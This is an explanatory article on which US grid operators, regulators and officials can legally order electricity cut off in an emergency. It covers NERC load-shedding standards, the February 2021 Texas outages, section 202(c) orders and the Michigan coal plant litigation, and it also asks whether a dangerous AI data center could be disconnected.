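# Legal authority to order emergency shutdown of electric power

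## What does it take to switch off someone's electricity?

Legal authority to order an emergency shutdown of electric power is the right to make a utility stop delivering electricity to some or all of its customers. It may belong to a grid operator, a regulator, a minister or a head of government. Most of this authority exists to keep the grid running. Supply and demand on a power network must match at every moment, so when supply runs short, operators cut off some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. The industry calls this load shedding, where "load" means both the electricity customers draw and the customers themselves. Far less law covers emergencies in which the grid is healthy and the danger comes from what the electricity powers, such as dangerous AI hardware.

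Physically, switching off someone's electricity means opening a switch or circuit breaker so that a line, a district or a single site stops receiving grid power. Engineers call this de-energization. Much of the law depends on which switch is opened and who controls it.

### From the power plant to the meter

The U.S. Department of Energy's *How It Works* (2023), a primer for state and local officials, describes how electricity gets from power plants to customers. Plants generate it at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts (kV). A "step-up" substation raises the voltage for transmission, typically to between 115 and 765 kV, because high voltage loses less energy over long distances. Closer to customers, "step-down" substations lower it again, sometimes by way of a sub-transmission network at 34 to 69 kV. In the last stage, distribution, circuits called feeders carry the power, usually below 34 kV, from a distribution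 substation to transformers near the customers, which reduce the voltage once more for homes and businesses.

Substations along the way hold transformers, breakers, switches, and the relays that trip a breaker when they detect a fault. Opening a breaker on a transmission line does not necessarily cut off more people than opening one on a feeder, because the transmission network is a mesh and power can usually flow around one open line. Most feeders branch like a tree, so everyone beyond an open breaker loses power.

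| Where the switch sits | Who usually operates it | Who loses grid power when it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or substation | The transmission owner, often on a regional grid operator's instructions | Often nobody, unless the line is a customer's only supply |
| Feeder breaker at a distribution substation | The distribution utility, which owns the local wires | Every customer on that feeder |
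| Substation serving one large site | The utility on the grid side, the customer on its own side | That site |
| Main breaker inside a building | The customer | That building |

A utility may own its transmission lines but hand their operation to a regional organization (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Who Are the Major Players in Electric Grid Reliability?*). *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Berkeley Lab survey of ways to connect large customers faster, gives the example of a 10-megawatt (MW) site joining a distribution network in the Midwest. Even a fairly modest customer like this can have three organizations upstream of it. The local utility and the transmission owner, which may be separate companies, would each probably have to study the connection, and the regional operator would have to coordinate with them.

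### Why a data center can go dark on its own

Large data centers usually bypass the distribution network. According to RMI, an energy research organization, sites above roughly 20 MW need a direct connection to the transmission system. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission (2026) also finds that many very large users bypass distribution. Kahrl and Frick describe a less strict division, which depends on cost and the network available nearby as well as size.

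Supplying a very large customer at high voltage keeps the current low enough for the wires to carry. In a three-phase system, the kind that grids use, power is roughly P = √3 × V × I, where V is the voltage between wires and I is the current in each. A 100 MW data center on a 12.5 kV feeder would draw about 4,600 amperes, several times what ordinary feeder wire can carry. At 230 kV it would draw about 250 amperes, so it makes sense to run a high-voltage line to the site and build a substation there for that one customer.

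Opening the breakers at a dedicated substation cuts off the site without cutting power to its neighbors. But a 2 MW server hall in an office district will often share a feeder with apartments, shops and perhaps a clinic, and opening the feeder breaker cuts power to all of them. To isolate the hall alone, either the utility has to use a switch at the building's own transformer, which may mean sending a crew, or someone inside has to open the main breaker.

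In colocation, organizations keep their own servers in rented space inside someone else's data center, so cutting power even at a dedicated substation stops every tenant's servers. *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), recommends dividing large sites into blocks that operators can disconnect separately. This would make cuts more precise, but the blocks are meant to match the size of the cut to the shortage and may not line up with any particular tenant's machines. The guideline also describes a newer complication, in which some computing jobs run across several distant data centers at once and a voltage dip at one can reduce demand at all of them, including sites the fault never touched. NERC adds that this effect is not yet well documented.

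### Power the utility does not supply

When the utility opens its breaker, it stops delivering electricity. The site may go on consuming it.

When a data center loses grid power, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply keep the computers running until generators take over. The California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) describes how a site's control system can respond to a brief voltage dip as if it were a lasting one and move some or all of the facility onto its own batteries and generators. NERC reports that many large customers make this switch automatically, even when the fault is remote and their grid service is never interrupted. Both organizations worry that these sites disconnect too readily, since a sudden loss of load can destabilize the grid. Deliberately cutting the grid supply would also trigger the backup power.

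Backup generation here means generators or batteries at a customer's site that normally run only when grid power fails. How long they last depends on fuel and battery size. The NERC guideline recommends that grid companies ask large customers how long they can run disconnected from the utility. The guideline is not binding, so a utility may well not know this for a given site.

On-site generation means power plants at the customer's premises that supply it routinely, with or without a grid connection. Kahrl and Frick distinguish plants that sit behind the customer's meter from plants that have their own meter and connection. Grid operators can typically monitor separately metered plants, direct their output and disconnect them in an emergency, but they have historically had little visibility into or control over plants behind the meter. Some sites may have no grid connection at all. The Utah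 Code's *Large-Scale Electric Service Requirements* provide for a "closed private generation system", which serves customers with a combined demand of at least 100 MW and operates independently of any utility's transmission network. An order to a utility could not cut off a customer relying wholly on such a system, since the utility has no switch to open.

### Who gives the instructions

In the United States, the decision to cut power in a regional emergency usually comes from a balancing authority, which keeps generation and load equal in its area from moment to moment. There are more than 60, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's undated primer *How it Works*. Some are individual utilities. Others are regional transmission organizations (RTOs) or independent system operators (ISOs), which run the grid for many utilities and together cover about two-thirds of the nation's load. In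 a severe shortage, the balancing authority tells each utility how much load to shed. The utility then chooses which circuits to disconnect, usually sparing those that serve hospitals and water treatment plants.

Reliability coordinators rank above balancing authorities. They have the highest operating authority over a wide part of the grid and can act to prevent or contain an emergency there. One organization may fill both roles, as does PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. Under NERC's rules, every load falls under exactly one balancing authority, and every balancing authority under exactly one reliability coordinator, so in principle it is always clear whose instructions apply.

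An RTO is a private nonprofit that owns neither power lines nor plants, and according to the Energy Department's primer, it has no enforcement authority over those who do. Its instructions get much of their force from mandatory reliability standards. NERC writes these standards and its regional entities enforce them, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a federal body of five members who serve fixed terms. There are more than 100 such standards and six regional entities (FERC, 2024). The standards bind the users, owners and operators of the bulk system of power plants and transmission lines. They do not cover the distribution network, where most customers are connected.

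State public utility commissions are the main regulators of investor-owned distribution utilities, while local governments or elected boards usually oversee municipal utilities and cooperatives. The commissions also approve tariffs, the published terms under which a regulated utility serves its customers and may disconnect them.

The Department of Energy's emergency powers over the grid come chiefly from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary issue temporary orders during a war or an electricity emergency. The department does not run the grid from day to day. Congress moved the 202(c) power to the department in 1977 and gave most other federal electricity regulation to FERC.

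### Where federal authority stops

Congress set the basic division between federal and state authority over electricity in 1935. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, recounts that the Supreme Court had limited the states' ability to regulate electricity sales across state borders, and that the amended Federal Power Act put a federal commission in charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a buyer who will resell the power. States kept authority over retail sales and the siting of power plants and lines, along with most authority over generation and local distribution.

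Texas is the usual exception because its main grid operator, ERCOT, is outside FERC's authority over wholesale markets and interstate transmission. ERCOT must still follow federal reliability rules.

Elsewhere, the line between federal and state authority is less clear in practice than in the statute. Kahrl and Frick note that no fixed voltage separates transmission from distribution. California's three big investor-owned utilities each place the boundary at a different voltage (60, 69 and 115 kV), and FERC settles doubtful cases with a seven-factor test. Most large loads are also retail customers. A data center may take its power directly from a federally regulated transmission line but buy that power under a tariff approved by a state commission. An order to cut it off could therefore concern either transmission, which is under federal authority, or retail service, which is under state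 authority.

The division between federal and state authority was still in dispute in 2026. In June, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centers, but stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). In October, it rejected most of PJM's plan, which would have curtailed large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC said that this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Grid operators filed further proposals in November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC's decision to reject a curtailment plan partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction is good evidence that the division still matters,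 even for the largest customers.

### Five questions for any shutdown power

Powers over electricity differ so much in wording that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who decides?
2. What event triggers the power?
3. Who must obey?
4. What can the order require?
5. How long does it last, and who can review it?

The U.S. energy secretary issued the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* at PJM's request on January 26, 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, after finding that demand had jumped and that electricity and generating plants were in short supply. The order applied to PJM and to backup generators at data centers and other large commercial and industrial sites, but not to those at hospitals, 911 call centers, water works and similar sites. It let PJM require the generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the highest of three alert levels, when operators cut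 power to customers who have not agreed to interruption. PJM had to report any use of the order to the department within a day, and the order expired five days after it was issued. Courts can review such orders. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down another section 202(c) order, which had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

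This order required customers to switch their own equipment on, not off. It is unusual for an order to extend beyond the utility to customers' equipment.

An order to a utility to stop delivering electricity differs from an order to a customer to stop using it. The utility can cut delivery with its own breakers whether or not the customer cooperates, but a customer with generators can keep running. An order to stop using electricity covers the generators too, but it works only if the customer complies or someone enters the site and forces it to. It also needs a law that applies to electricity users, and most grid law applies to the companies that make, carry and sell power. The United States has issued orders to energy users before. During the First World War, the federal Fuel Administration forbade the heating of certain buildings on Mondays to save coal.

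The legal trigger matters most in a non-grid emergency, where cutting power might stop a danger even though the electricity supply is adequate. Suppose a live line snaps and falls on dry grass on a mild day, when there is more than enough generating capacity. The reason to cut the power is the risk of fire. Some utilities install protection that automatically de-energizes a broken line for this reason, and hardly anyone would dispute a company's right to open its own breaker on its own damaged wire. The authority is harder to find when the wire is sound and the hazard is a machine inside the customer's building. The utility then has no fault of its own to clear, and a law that takes effect only in a shortage doesn't authorize anyone to order the shutoff.

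## How do grid operators cut load in an emergency?

Most emergency power cuts in the United States need no government order. When a grid operator sees that demand is exceeding supply or that a transmission line is overloaded, it instructs utilities to disconnect customers. The utilities must obey, because a federal statute gives the electricity industry's operating rules the force of law.

### How an industry rulebook became binding

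The statute is section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress enacted in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces it to the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, the worst in the country's history. Draft bills for mandatory reliability standards had existed since at least 1998, and the blackout created the political pressure to pass one.

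Under section 215, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, NERC drafts a standard and files it with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, in the public interest and not unduly discriminatory. FERC can also send a draft back, or tell NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. Congress specified that the body in NERC's position is not part of the federal government, so a private organization writes the rules for cutting power to customers.

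Most of the switches used to cut power are on local distribution wires, which the standards do not cover, but the standards do apply to the companies that own those wires. A distribution utility must comply as a user of the bulk system because it draws its power from it, and NERC's operating standards list "distribution providers" among the companies that must carry out instructions.

The main standard for emergencies is EOP-011-4, which FERC approved in February 2024. A commissioner writing separately in FERC's *Docket No. RD24-1-000* (2024) calculated that it would take effect that October, and by January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy was describing it as mandatory and enforceable. Each balancing authority and each transmission operator (the body that runs the high-voltage lines in an area) must keep an emergency plan and have its reliability coordinator review it.

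The plans have to provide for load shedding, which works in three ways, one manual and two automatic. In manual load shedding, a control-room operator tells the utility to open breakers, which it usually does by remote control. This suits a problem that develops over minutes.

Underfrequency load shedding cuts load automatically when generators slow down. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), a frequency set by how fast the generators turn. When load exceeds generation, the frequency falls, and if it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. Relays on selected feeders detect the drop and open the breakers, typically within half a second. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), Texas utilities had to set their relays to drop at least 5% of load at 59.3 Hz, 15% at 58.9 Hz and 25% at 58.5 Hz. Undervoltage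 load shedding uses similar relays that respond to low voltage, because voltage can collapse in one area while the frequency stays normal.

Transmission operators must minimize the overlap between circuits used for manual load shedding and those used for automatic load shedding. If a utility has already switched off a feeder manually, the relay on that feeder can't reduce load any further.

### The three alert levels

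The industry calls its three-level alert the Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), and it calls customers who have not agreed to interruption "firm load." In Texas, ERCOT tied each level to its reserves, the spare capacity that can respond quickly to a loss of generation.

| Level | What it means | ERCOT's trigger in February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available generation is in use or committed, and reserves are at risk | Reserves below 2,300 MW |
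| EEA 2 | The operator calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use, and may appeal to the public | Reserves below 1,750 MW, or frequency that operators cannot hold above 59.91 Hz |
| EEA 3 | The operator is cutting firm load or is about to | Reserves below 1,430 MW |

Only a reliability coordinator can declare an alert, on its own initiative or at a balancing authority's request. The coordinator may go straight to level 3. Before requesting level 3, a balancing authority must have started every generator that can run in time and used its agreements with interruptible customers.

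Once EEA 3 is declared, the balancing authority must take whatever action is necessary to limit the risk to the wider grid. EOP-011-4 lists load shedding as a possible action, but the declaration does not itself disconnect anyone. The alert can also outlast the cuts. ERCOT's chief executive told Congress that ERCOT stayed at EEA 3 after reconnecting customers late on February 17, 2021, because it feared another shortage (Magness (2021), in *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*).

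### The duty to obey

The reliability coordinator can instruct balancing authorities, transmission operators and distribution utilities. Balancing authorities and transmission operators can instruct distribution utilities and each other. Usually the balancing authority orders the transmission operator to shed load, and the transmission operator opens its own breakers or tells the distribution utility to open feeders.

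NERC's *Transmission Operations* and *Reliability Coordination*, the standards that create the duty to obey, both let a company decline an instruction that it physically cannot carry out or that would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. For example, a utility could refuse to energize a line while a crew was working on it, or to open a switch carrying more current than it can interrupt. A company may not refuse because it disagrees that the cut is necessary or because of the cost to customers.

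A company that cannot comply with an instruction from its balancing authority or transmission operator must tell whichever one issued it. If the company relied on a legal or safety requirement as its reason, it must later be able to produce a copy of that requirement.

NERC puts disobedience in its highest category of violation risk. It can impose a penalty after notice and a chance for a hearing, but the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and asking does not suspend the penalty. FERC can also act on its own, even against a company that is about to break a standard. Section 215 sets no dollar figure, but it requires a penalty to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of efforts to remedy it. The threat of a penalty is a strong incentive to comply, but if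 a utility refuses during a fast-moving emergency, the fine will arrive long after the emergency is over.

Ordinary customers are not in the chain, but that may change for the largest computing sites. In July 2026 FERC told NERC to write standards for these sites and to revise its rules so that the companies responsible for them must register, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. NERC had already promised to file its first proposals by December 31, 2026, according to the same publication's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). Whether operators may cut data centers before other customers is a separate question.

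### Who goes dark, and for how long

ERCOT orders a total but "does not decide which customers are curtailed", Magness told Congress. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, expects each utility to cut its pro rata share of the total. The arithmetic is simple:

utility's cut = total cut × (utility's load ÷ total load)

Suppose an operator is serving 20,000 MW and has to shed 1,200 MW. A utility with 45% of the load cuts 540 MW, and three others with 30%, 15% and 10% cut 360, 180 and 120 MW.

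The smallest of the four utilities must now cut 120 MW of load. Suppose it has 200 feeders carrying 10 MW each. It keeps 50 in reserve because they have underfrequency relays, and it exempts another 40 because they serve hospitals or similar customers, which leaves 110. The utility switches off 12 of these at a time and changes the group every hour, so each feeder loses power for about one hour in nine. This is called a rolling blackout, and for most people it is a nuisance.

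In a deep shortage, when the operator has to shed 5,600 MW, or 28% of load, the same utility must keep 56 of its 110 available feeders off at any given time, so each is dark about half the time. Each feeder the utility protects lengthens the outages on the rest. If 94 feeders rather than 40 served critical customers, only 56 would be available, and the utility would have to keep all of them off. The neighborhoods on those feeders would stay dark until the shortage eased.

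In Texas, critical customers included hospitals, police and fire stations, water and wastewater plants, and people who depend on life-sustaining equipment at home. Because the utility switches whole feeders, a house that shares a feeder with a hospital may also keep its power. Industrial sites had to file paperwork to be protected. A gas pipeline company, for example, had to notify its local utility to be classed as critical, and Magness said the owners of gas facilities were solely responsible for applying.

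### Texas, February 2021

ERCOT used almost every part of this system on the night of February 15, 2021, when extreme cold was shutting down power plants across Texas. It declared EEA 1 at 12:15 a.m. and called for 847 MW of cuts from customers who had agreed to reduce their use. When that was not enough, it declared EEA 2 at 1:07 a.m. and EEA 3 at 1:20 a.m., then began cutting firm load. FERC and NERC reconstructed the orders almost minute by minute.

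| Time (a.m.) | Additional cut ordered | Running total | Grid frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:45 | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 2:00 | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | Recovering; above 60 Hz by 2:02 |

Texas power plants were failing faster than grid operators could cut demand. At 1:51 a.m. the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at power plants. If the timer had run out, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW more generation. The frequency fell as low as 59.304 Hz and rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. That left 4 minutes and 37 seconds on the timer, the source of the widely repeated figure for how close the grid came to collapse.

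Collapse was likely but not certain. Most of the automatic load shedding was still unused because its first step was set at 59.3 Hz, just below the lowest frequency recorded, although a few relays tripped early and cut about 276 MW. FERC and NERC concluded that only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread once the relays acted, and that the sudden loss of load might have knocked out more plants. Magness said a complete blackout would probably have left every ERCOT customer without grid power for several days to several weeks. He was defending his own organization's decisions, but the inquiry also found that operators were right to order the cuts.

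The frequency returned to normal soon after 2 a.m., but the shortage continued. By that evening ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of load cut, and firm-load cuts continued for nearly three days. Smaller cuts by SPP and by MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, brought the total to 23,418 MW, the largest controlled cut to firm load in U.S. history. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, and most of the deaths had some connection to the outages.

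Rotation failed for roughly the same reason as in the worked example. Utilities had planned to rotate much smaller cuts, but ERCOT was ordering between 14% and 28% of its peak load off at once. Utilities also had to keep at least another 25% available for automatic load shedding and protect critical customers. This left them with too few feeders to rotate the outages. Some cut circuits they normally reserved for the automatic relays, which kept the cuts going but weakened the last defense against another sudden fall in frequency.

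The cuts also worsened the shortage. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed had no protection from load shedding, so utilities cut power to some facilities that supplied fuel to power plants. It is unclear how much this added to the shortage, because frozen equipment and storm damage were shutting down gas sites at the same time and investigators could not separate the effects. Freezing at the power plants was the biggest cause of lost generation, followed by problems with gas supply.

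The current EOP-011 is partly meant to keep operators from cutting power to gas facilities that serve power plants. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* calls protecting these facilities essential to reliable operation. Transmission operators must now account for critical gas facilities in their load-shedding plans, and each year they must notify the distribution utilities that have to help shed load (Camacho, in *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*). The new rule fixes an obvious mistake, but it also leaves fewer feeders to share the outages. If operators had to cut 20,000 MW again, the remaining customers could expect longer outages unless utilities learned to switch smaller blocks of load.

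### Cutting load when supply is adequate

An operator can use these procedures even without a shortage of generation. On the same morning that ERCOT was struggling to maintain its frequency, ice brought down two transmission lines in MISO's part of eastern Texas. Generators there were also failing, and the remaining lines overloaded. MISO declared a transmission emergency and ordered 800 MW of firm load off in two steps. It did not reach EEA 3 in the region until the following evening. An operator would have the same authority to cut load if a similar overload happened on a mild day with plenty of power plants running.

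An operator needs a threat to the grid to justify cutting load. NERC's standards tell balancing authorities and transmission operators to act "to maintain the reliability" of their areas. Section 215 defines reliable operation as keeping the system within its thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance does not lead to instability or cascading failure. The section does not authorize standards for the safety of electric facilities or services, and it leaves states free to act on safety as long as they do not contradict a reliability standard. These provisions do not cover a dangerous machine that draws a steady, modest amount of power from a healthy grid, so an operator would need some other legal authority to order its supply cut.

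An operator could arguably disconnect a site whose demand swings violently enough to destabilize the network, because that is a reliability problem whatever the site is used for. The statute also counts a cyberattack among the disturbances that the grid must withstand, so an operator might argue for disconnecting a data center whose computers were attacking the operator's control systems. That argument would cover attacks on equipment essential to the bulk-power system, but not an attack on a bank or a hospital.

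The legal limit may also be hard to enforce in the moment. A distribution utility must obey even if the operator gives no reason, and with only minutes to respond, it will generally assume there is one. It could refuse if disconnecting the customer would break a state rule, but someone in its control room would have to know the rule and be confident enough to rely on it. The utility might well obey an improper instruction, leaving any challenge until afterwards.

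## What can the US energy secretary order under section 202(c)?

The energy secretary has much wider discretion than a grid operator. Under section 202(c), the secretary can order companies to run power plants, connect lines and move electricity, even if no one has asked for help. In September 2026, a federal appeals court narrowed the range of emergencies that qualify. It is still unsettled whether the secretary can use the section to cut customers off.

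### What the statute allows

Almost all of this authority comes from one long sentence whose main wording has not changed since 1935. *16 USC 824a* gives the authority to "the Commission", meaning the old Federal Power Commission, but the energy secretary now exercises it.

| Words of the statute | Effect |
|---|---|
| "During the continuance of any war in which the United States is engaged" | The secretary can act in wartime without finding a shortage |
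| "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" | Covers a heat wave, for example |
| "a shortage of electric energy", or of facilities to generate or transmit it | Covers too little power, too few plants or too few lines |
| a shortage of "fuel or water for generating facilities" | Covers a gas shortage, or a drought at a hydroelectric dam |
| "or other causes" | Covers causes that Congress did not list |
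| "upon its own motion or upon complaint" | Nobody has to request the order |
| "with or without notice, hearing, or report" | The secretary can act at once |
| "temporary connections of facilities" | The secretary can have companies join their systems together |
| "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" | The secretary can have companies produce, supply, exchange or carry power |
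| "as in its judgment will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest" | The secretary chooses among these measures |

The vaguest phrase is "other causes". The statute does not define "emergency", so on a literal reading the secretary could declare one over a chemical leak. But courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering things similar to those listed, and everything on this list affects the supply of electricity. On that reading, sabotage at a substation would qualify, but a chemical leak would qualify only if it disabled power plants.

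Grammatically, the word "temporary" applies only to connections, and the sentence sets no time limit on an order to generate or deliver power. If the affected companies cannot agree on terms, including who pays, the department can set them.

The department's 1981 regulations treat an emergency as a problem of supply. Their title refers to transferring electricity "to Alleviate an Emergency Shortage of Electric Power". When it issued them, the department explained that a utility could seek help during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself", according to the Congressional Research Service. However, the regulations' definition of an emergency also covers long periods of insufficient supply caused by poor planning or a failure to build. The department relied on that passage in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) to justify keeping an old coal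 plant open. It added that the definition is mainly guidance for companies applying for help and does not limit a secretary who acts on their own initiative.

### The 90-day limit and the route to court

Congress added environmental rules to the section in 2015. Before then, a plant owner who obeyed an order to run might have broken a pollution limit. The amendment in effect waives environmental law where the order requires it, but the department must limit the order to the hours necessary, follow environmental law as far as practicable and minimize environmental harm.

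Section 202(c) sets a 90-day limit only on orders that may conflict with environmental rules, and the department can renew those orders for further 90-day periods for as long as it finds that necessary. An order to open a breaker would usually not conflict with those rules, so it would have no fixed time limit. A House bill, H.R. 7977, would apply the 90-day limit to every order.

A party that objects to an order has 30 days to ask the department to reconsider. If the department does not act within another 30 days, the law treats the request as denied. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Denial of Rehearing by Operation of Law* (2026) records that challenges to an order of May 18, 2026 were denied this way. After a denial, the challenger has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

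On April 29, 2026, the power suppliers Tri-State and Platte River (2026) filed a court petition against a four-month-old order to keep a Colorado coal plant available. A 90-day order can therefore expire before the case reaches a judge. Challengers can ask for a stay to suspend the order while the case continues, but a power cut lasting a few days would probably end before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

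### How secretaries have used the power

The Congressional Research Service lists 39 events that led to section 202(c) orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026. Only 16 began before 2025. It cites a separate compilation of 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War.

More than half of the events that led to orders since 2000 were heat waves, hurricanes or winter storms. Typically, a grid operator or utility that expects to run short of power asks for permission to run certain plants beyond their pollution limits. The shortest order on the list came during a Texas heat wave in September 2023 and covered four hours on each of two days. It allowed one coal unit and 16 gas units to exceed their limits if the grid needed them. The longest series of orders ran from June 2017 to March 2019 and kept two coal units in Virginia available while a transmission facility was under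 construction.

Every order from 2000 through 2024 either directed generators to run or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. The department has since used its authority more broadly. In 2025 it ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around power lines, and in 2026 it let grid operators call on customers' backup generators. It also began ordering power plants to stay open past their planned retirement, apparently without any request from their grid operators. One of those orders led to the first court ruling on the practice.

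### Michigan v. Department of Energy

The J.H. Campbell plant is an aging coal-fired power station in West Olive, Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025 and more than replace its output from other sources. The state's utility commission and MISO, the regional grid operator, had approved the plan. On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep the plant available. Utility Dive reported that, according to Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, nobody had asked for the order.

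Wright's main evidence was a summer forecast from NERC, which put MISO at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves when demand was high or plants produced little. The Department of Energy (2025) also pointed to recent plant closures in Michigan. But the same forecast put no region at high risk, and MISO's latest capacity auction had secured enough generation for the year, though with less to spare in summer. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) objects that NERC writes these forecasts to help states and grid operators plan, and that they cannot establish whether any particular plant is needed. This criticism is fair, because a forecast of thin margins across a region doesn't show that Campbell is the remedy.

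The Department of Energy made its fullest legal argument in January 2026, when it rejected objections to its second Campbell order. It noted that the section lets the secretary act whenever he "determines that an emergency exists" and does not use the word "imminent". The section also lists a shortage of generating facilities, which can take years to fix, so the department argued that a secretary who had to wait until a blackout was close would be too late to prevent it. It cited a 1947 precedent in which the Federal Power Commission used the section to head off an expected shortage in the Puget Sound area while acknowledging that current supply was adequate.

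The Federal Power Act reserves control of power plants to the states "except as specifically provided", and the department argued that section 202(c) is one of the exceptions. It also told the court that the secretary had no duty to "weigh alternatives", as Utility Dive reported.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a coalition of environmental groups challenged the order. They argued that an emergency is by definition sudden and pressing, and that the secretary was using the word to take over long-term planning that Congress had left to others. The Public Interest Organizations opposed a later Campbell order in their *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, arguing that the section covers only imminent, certain and unexpected shortfalls. At the hearing in May 2026, the challengers added that the secretary could act only if there was no alternative, according to Canary Media.

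The hard question was how early the secretary may step in. *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that one judge asked about a significant shortage that was still some way off but needed action now to avert it. The example is awkward for the challengers because an owner cannot easily bring back a dismantled plant. But it also raises a problem for the department, since almost any plant closure removes capacity that might be needed several years later. A secretary who could act on that basis could block nearly all closures.

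On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). All three judges agreed, as Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle reported in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (2026). Judge Pillard's opinion has three main steps.

The first concerns the text. The court read the listed emergencies as describing a substantial shortfall in energy supply that calls for immediate action.

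The court then considered the structure of section 202. Subsection (a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily. Subsection (b) lets FERC order a company to connect with others and to sell or exchange power, but only if a state or a utility asks. Subsection (c), which lets the secretary act alone, comes after both, and the court inferred that Congress meant it as a last resort.

The court then noted that states had controlled power plants for almost a century, while federal officials had used section 202(c) for short crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather.

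The court concluded that the department must identify "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply". The risk must also require an immediate response from the department rather than the states. The court wrote that the department's broader reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

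The challengers won only part of what they asked for. Under this test, the response must be urgent, but the shortage itself can be some way off. The court also accepted that the secretary can act when states, utilities and grid operators are "unable or unwilling to respond". A future secretary will no doubt argue that a state which approved a plant's closure was unwilling. That argument would have been hard to make about Campbell, because the state and MISO had examined the risk and approved replacements.

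### What has happened since the ruling

The ruling did not close the plant. The order the court struck down had expired in August 2025, and the department had been issuing new ones roughly every three months. It issued the seventh on November 13, 2026, two months after losing in court, as Walton reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026). Opponents must challenge each order separately, so a secretary can keep a plant running for some time on a legal theory that a court has already rejected.

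The department has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Cedar News, *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case*, 2026). A group of states led by West Virginia supports the request and contends that the decision weakened the department at a difficult time for the grid (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). By mid-November, there were no reports that the court had agreed. The September interpretation will govern later cases in the D.C. Circuit, where companies and states have also challenged orders for other plants, unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Other federal appeals courts can also hear such challenges and need not follow the D.C. Circuit's interpretation.

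Congress could also settle the matter. A Senate bill, S. 4337, would let the secretary delay a plant's retirement only when the grid operator requested it and nothing else would meet the emergency.

### Could the secretary order customers cut off?

Section 202(c) does not mention load shedding. In an ordinary shortage, the secretary has little need to order it, because grid operators can already tell utilities to disconnect customers. Whether the secretary can order it would matter if operators refused, or if the secretary wanted to disconnect a customer that operators had no reason to disconnect.

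One argument that the secretary can order a shutdown is that section 202(c) grants wide discretion. The Congressional Research Service describes the power as broad enough to require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. The secretary may order whatever "delivery" will best meet the emergency, which could plausibly include deciding who receives power and how much.

During a shortage, directing power to one customer can also require withholding it from another. Suppose one utility has 1,000 MW of generation and 1,000 MW of load, while its neighbor is 200 MW short and struggling to supply its hospitals. The secretary orders the first utility to send the neighbor 100 MW. With no spare generation, the first utility has to disconnect 100 MW of its own customers, even though the order doesn't mention a blackout.

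A comparison with subsection (b) suggests that Congress accepted this possibility. Under (b), FERC cannot force a utility to sell or exchange power if doing so would impair adequate service to its own customers. Subsection (c) has no such protection. The omission was probably deliberate, since Congress wrote the two provisions side by side. It also makes sense in an emergency, when a transfer that harmed nobody might not be enough.

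But in this example, the first utility still decides which feeders to switch off, and the secretary's purpose is to supply the neighbor. To order a particular factory or data center cut off, the secretary would have to interpret the authority to require delivery of electricity as authority to forbid it.

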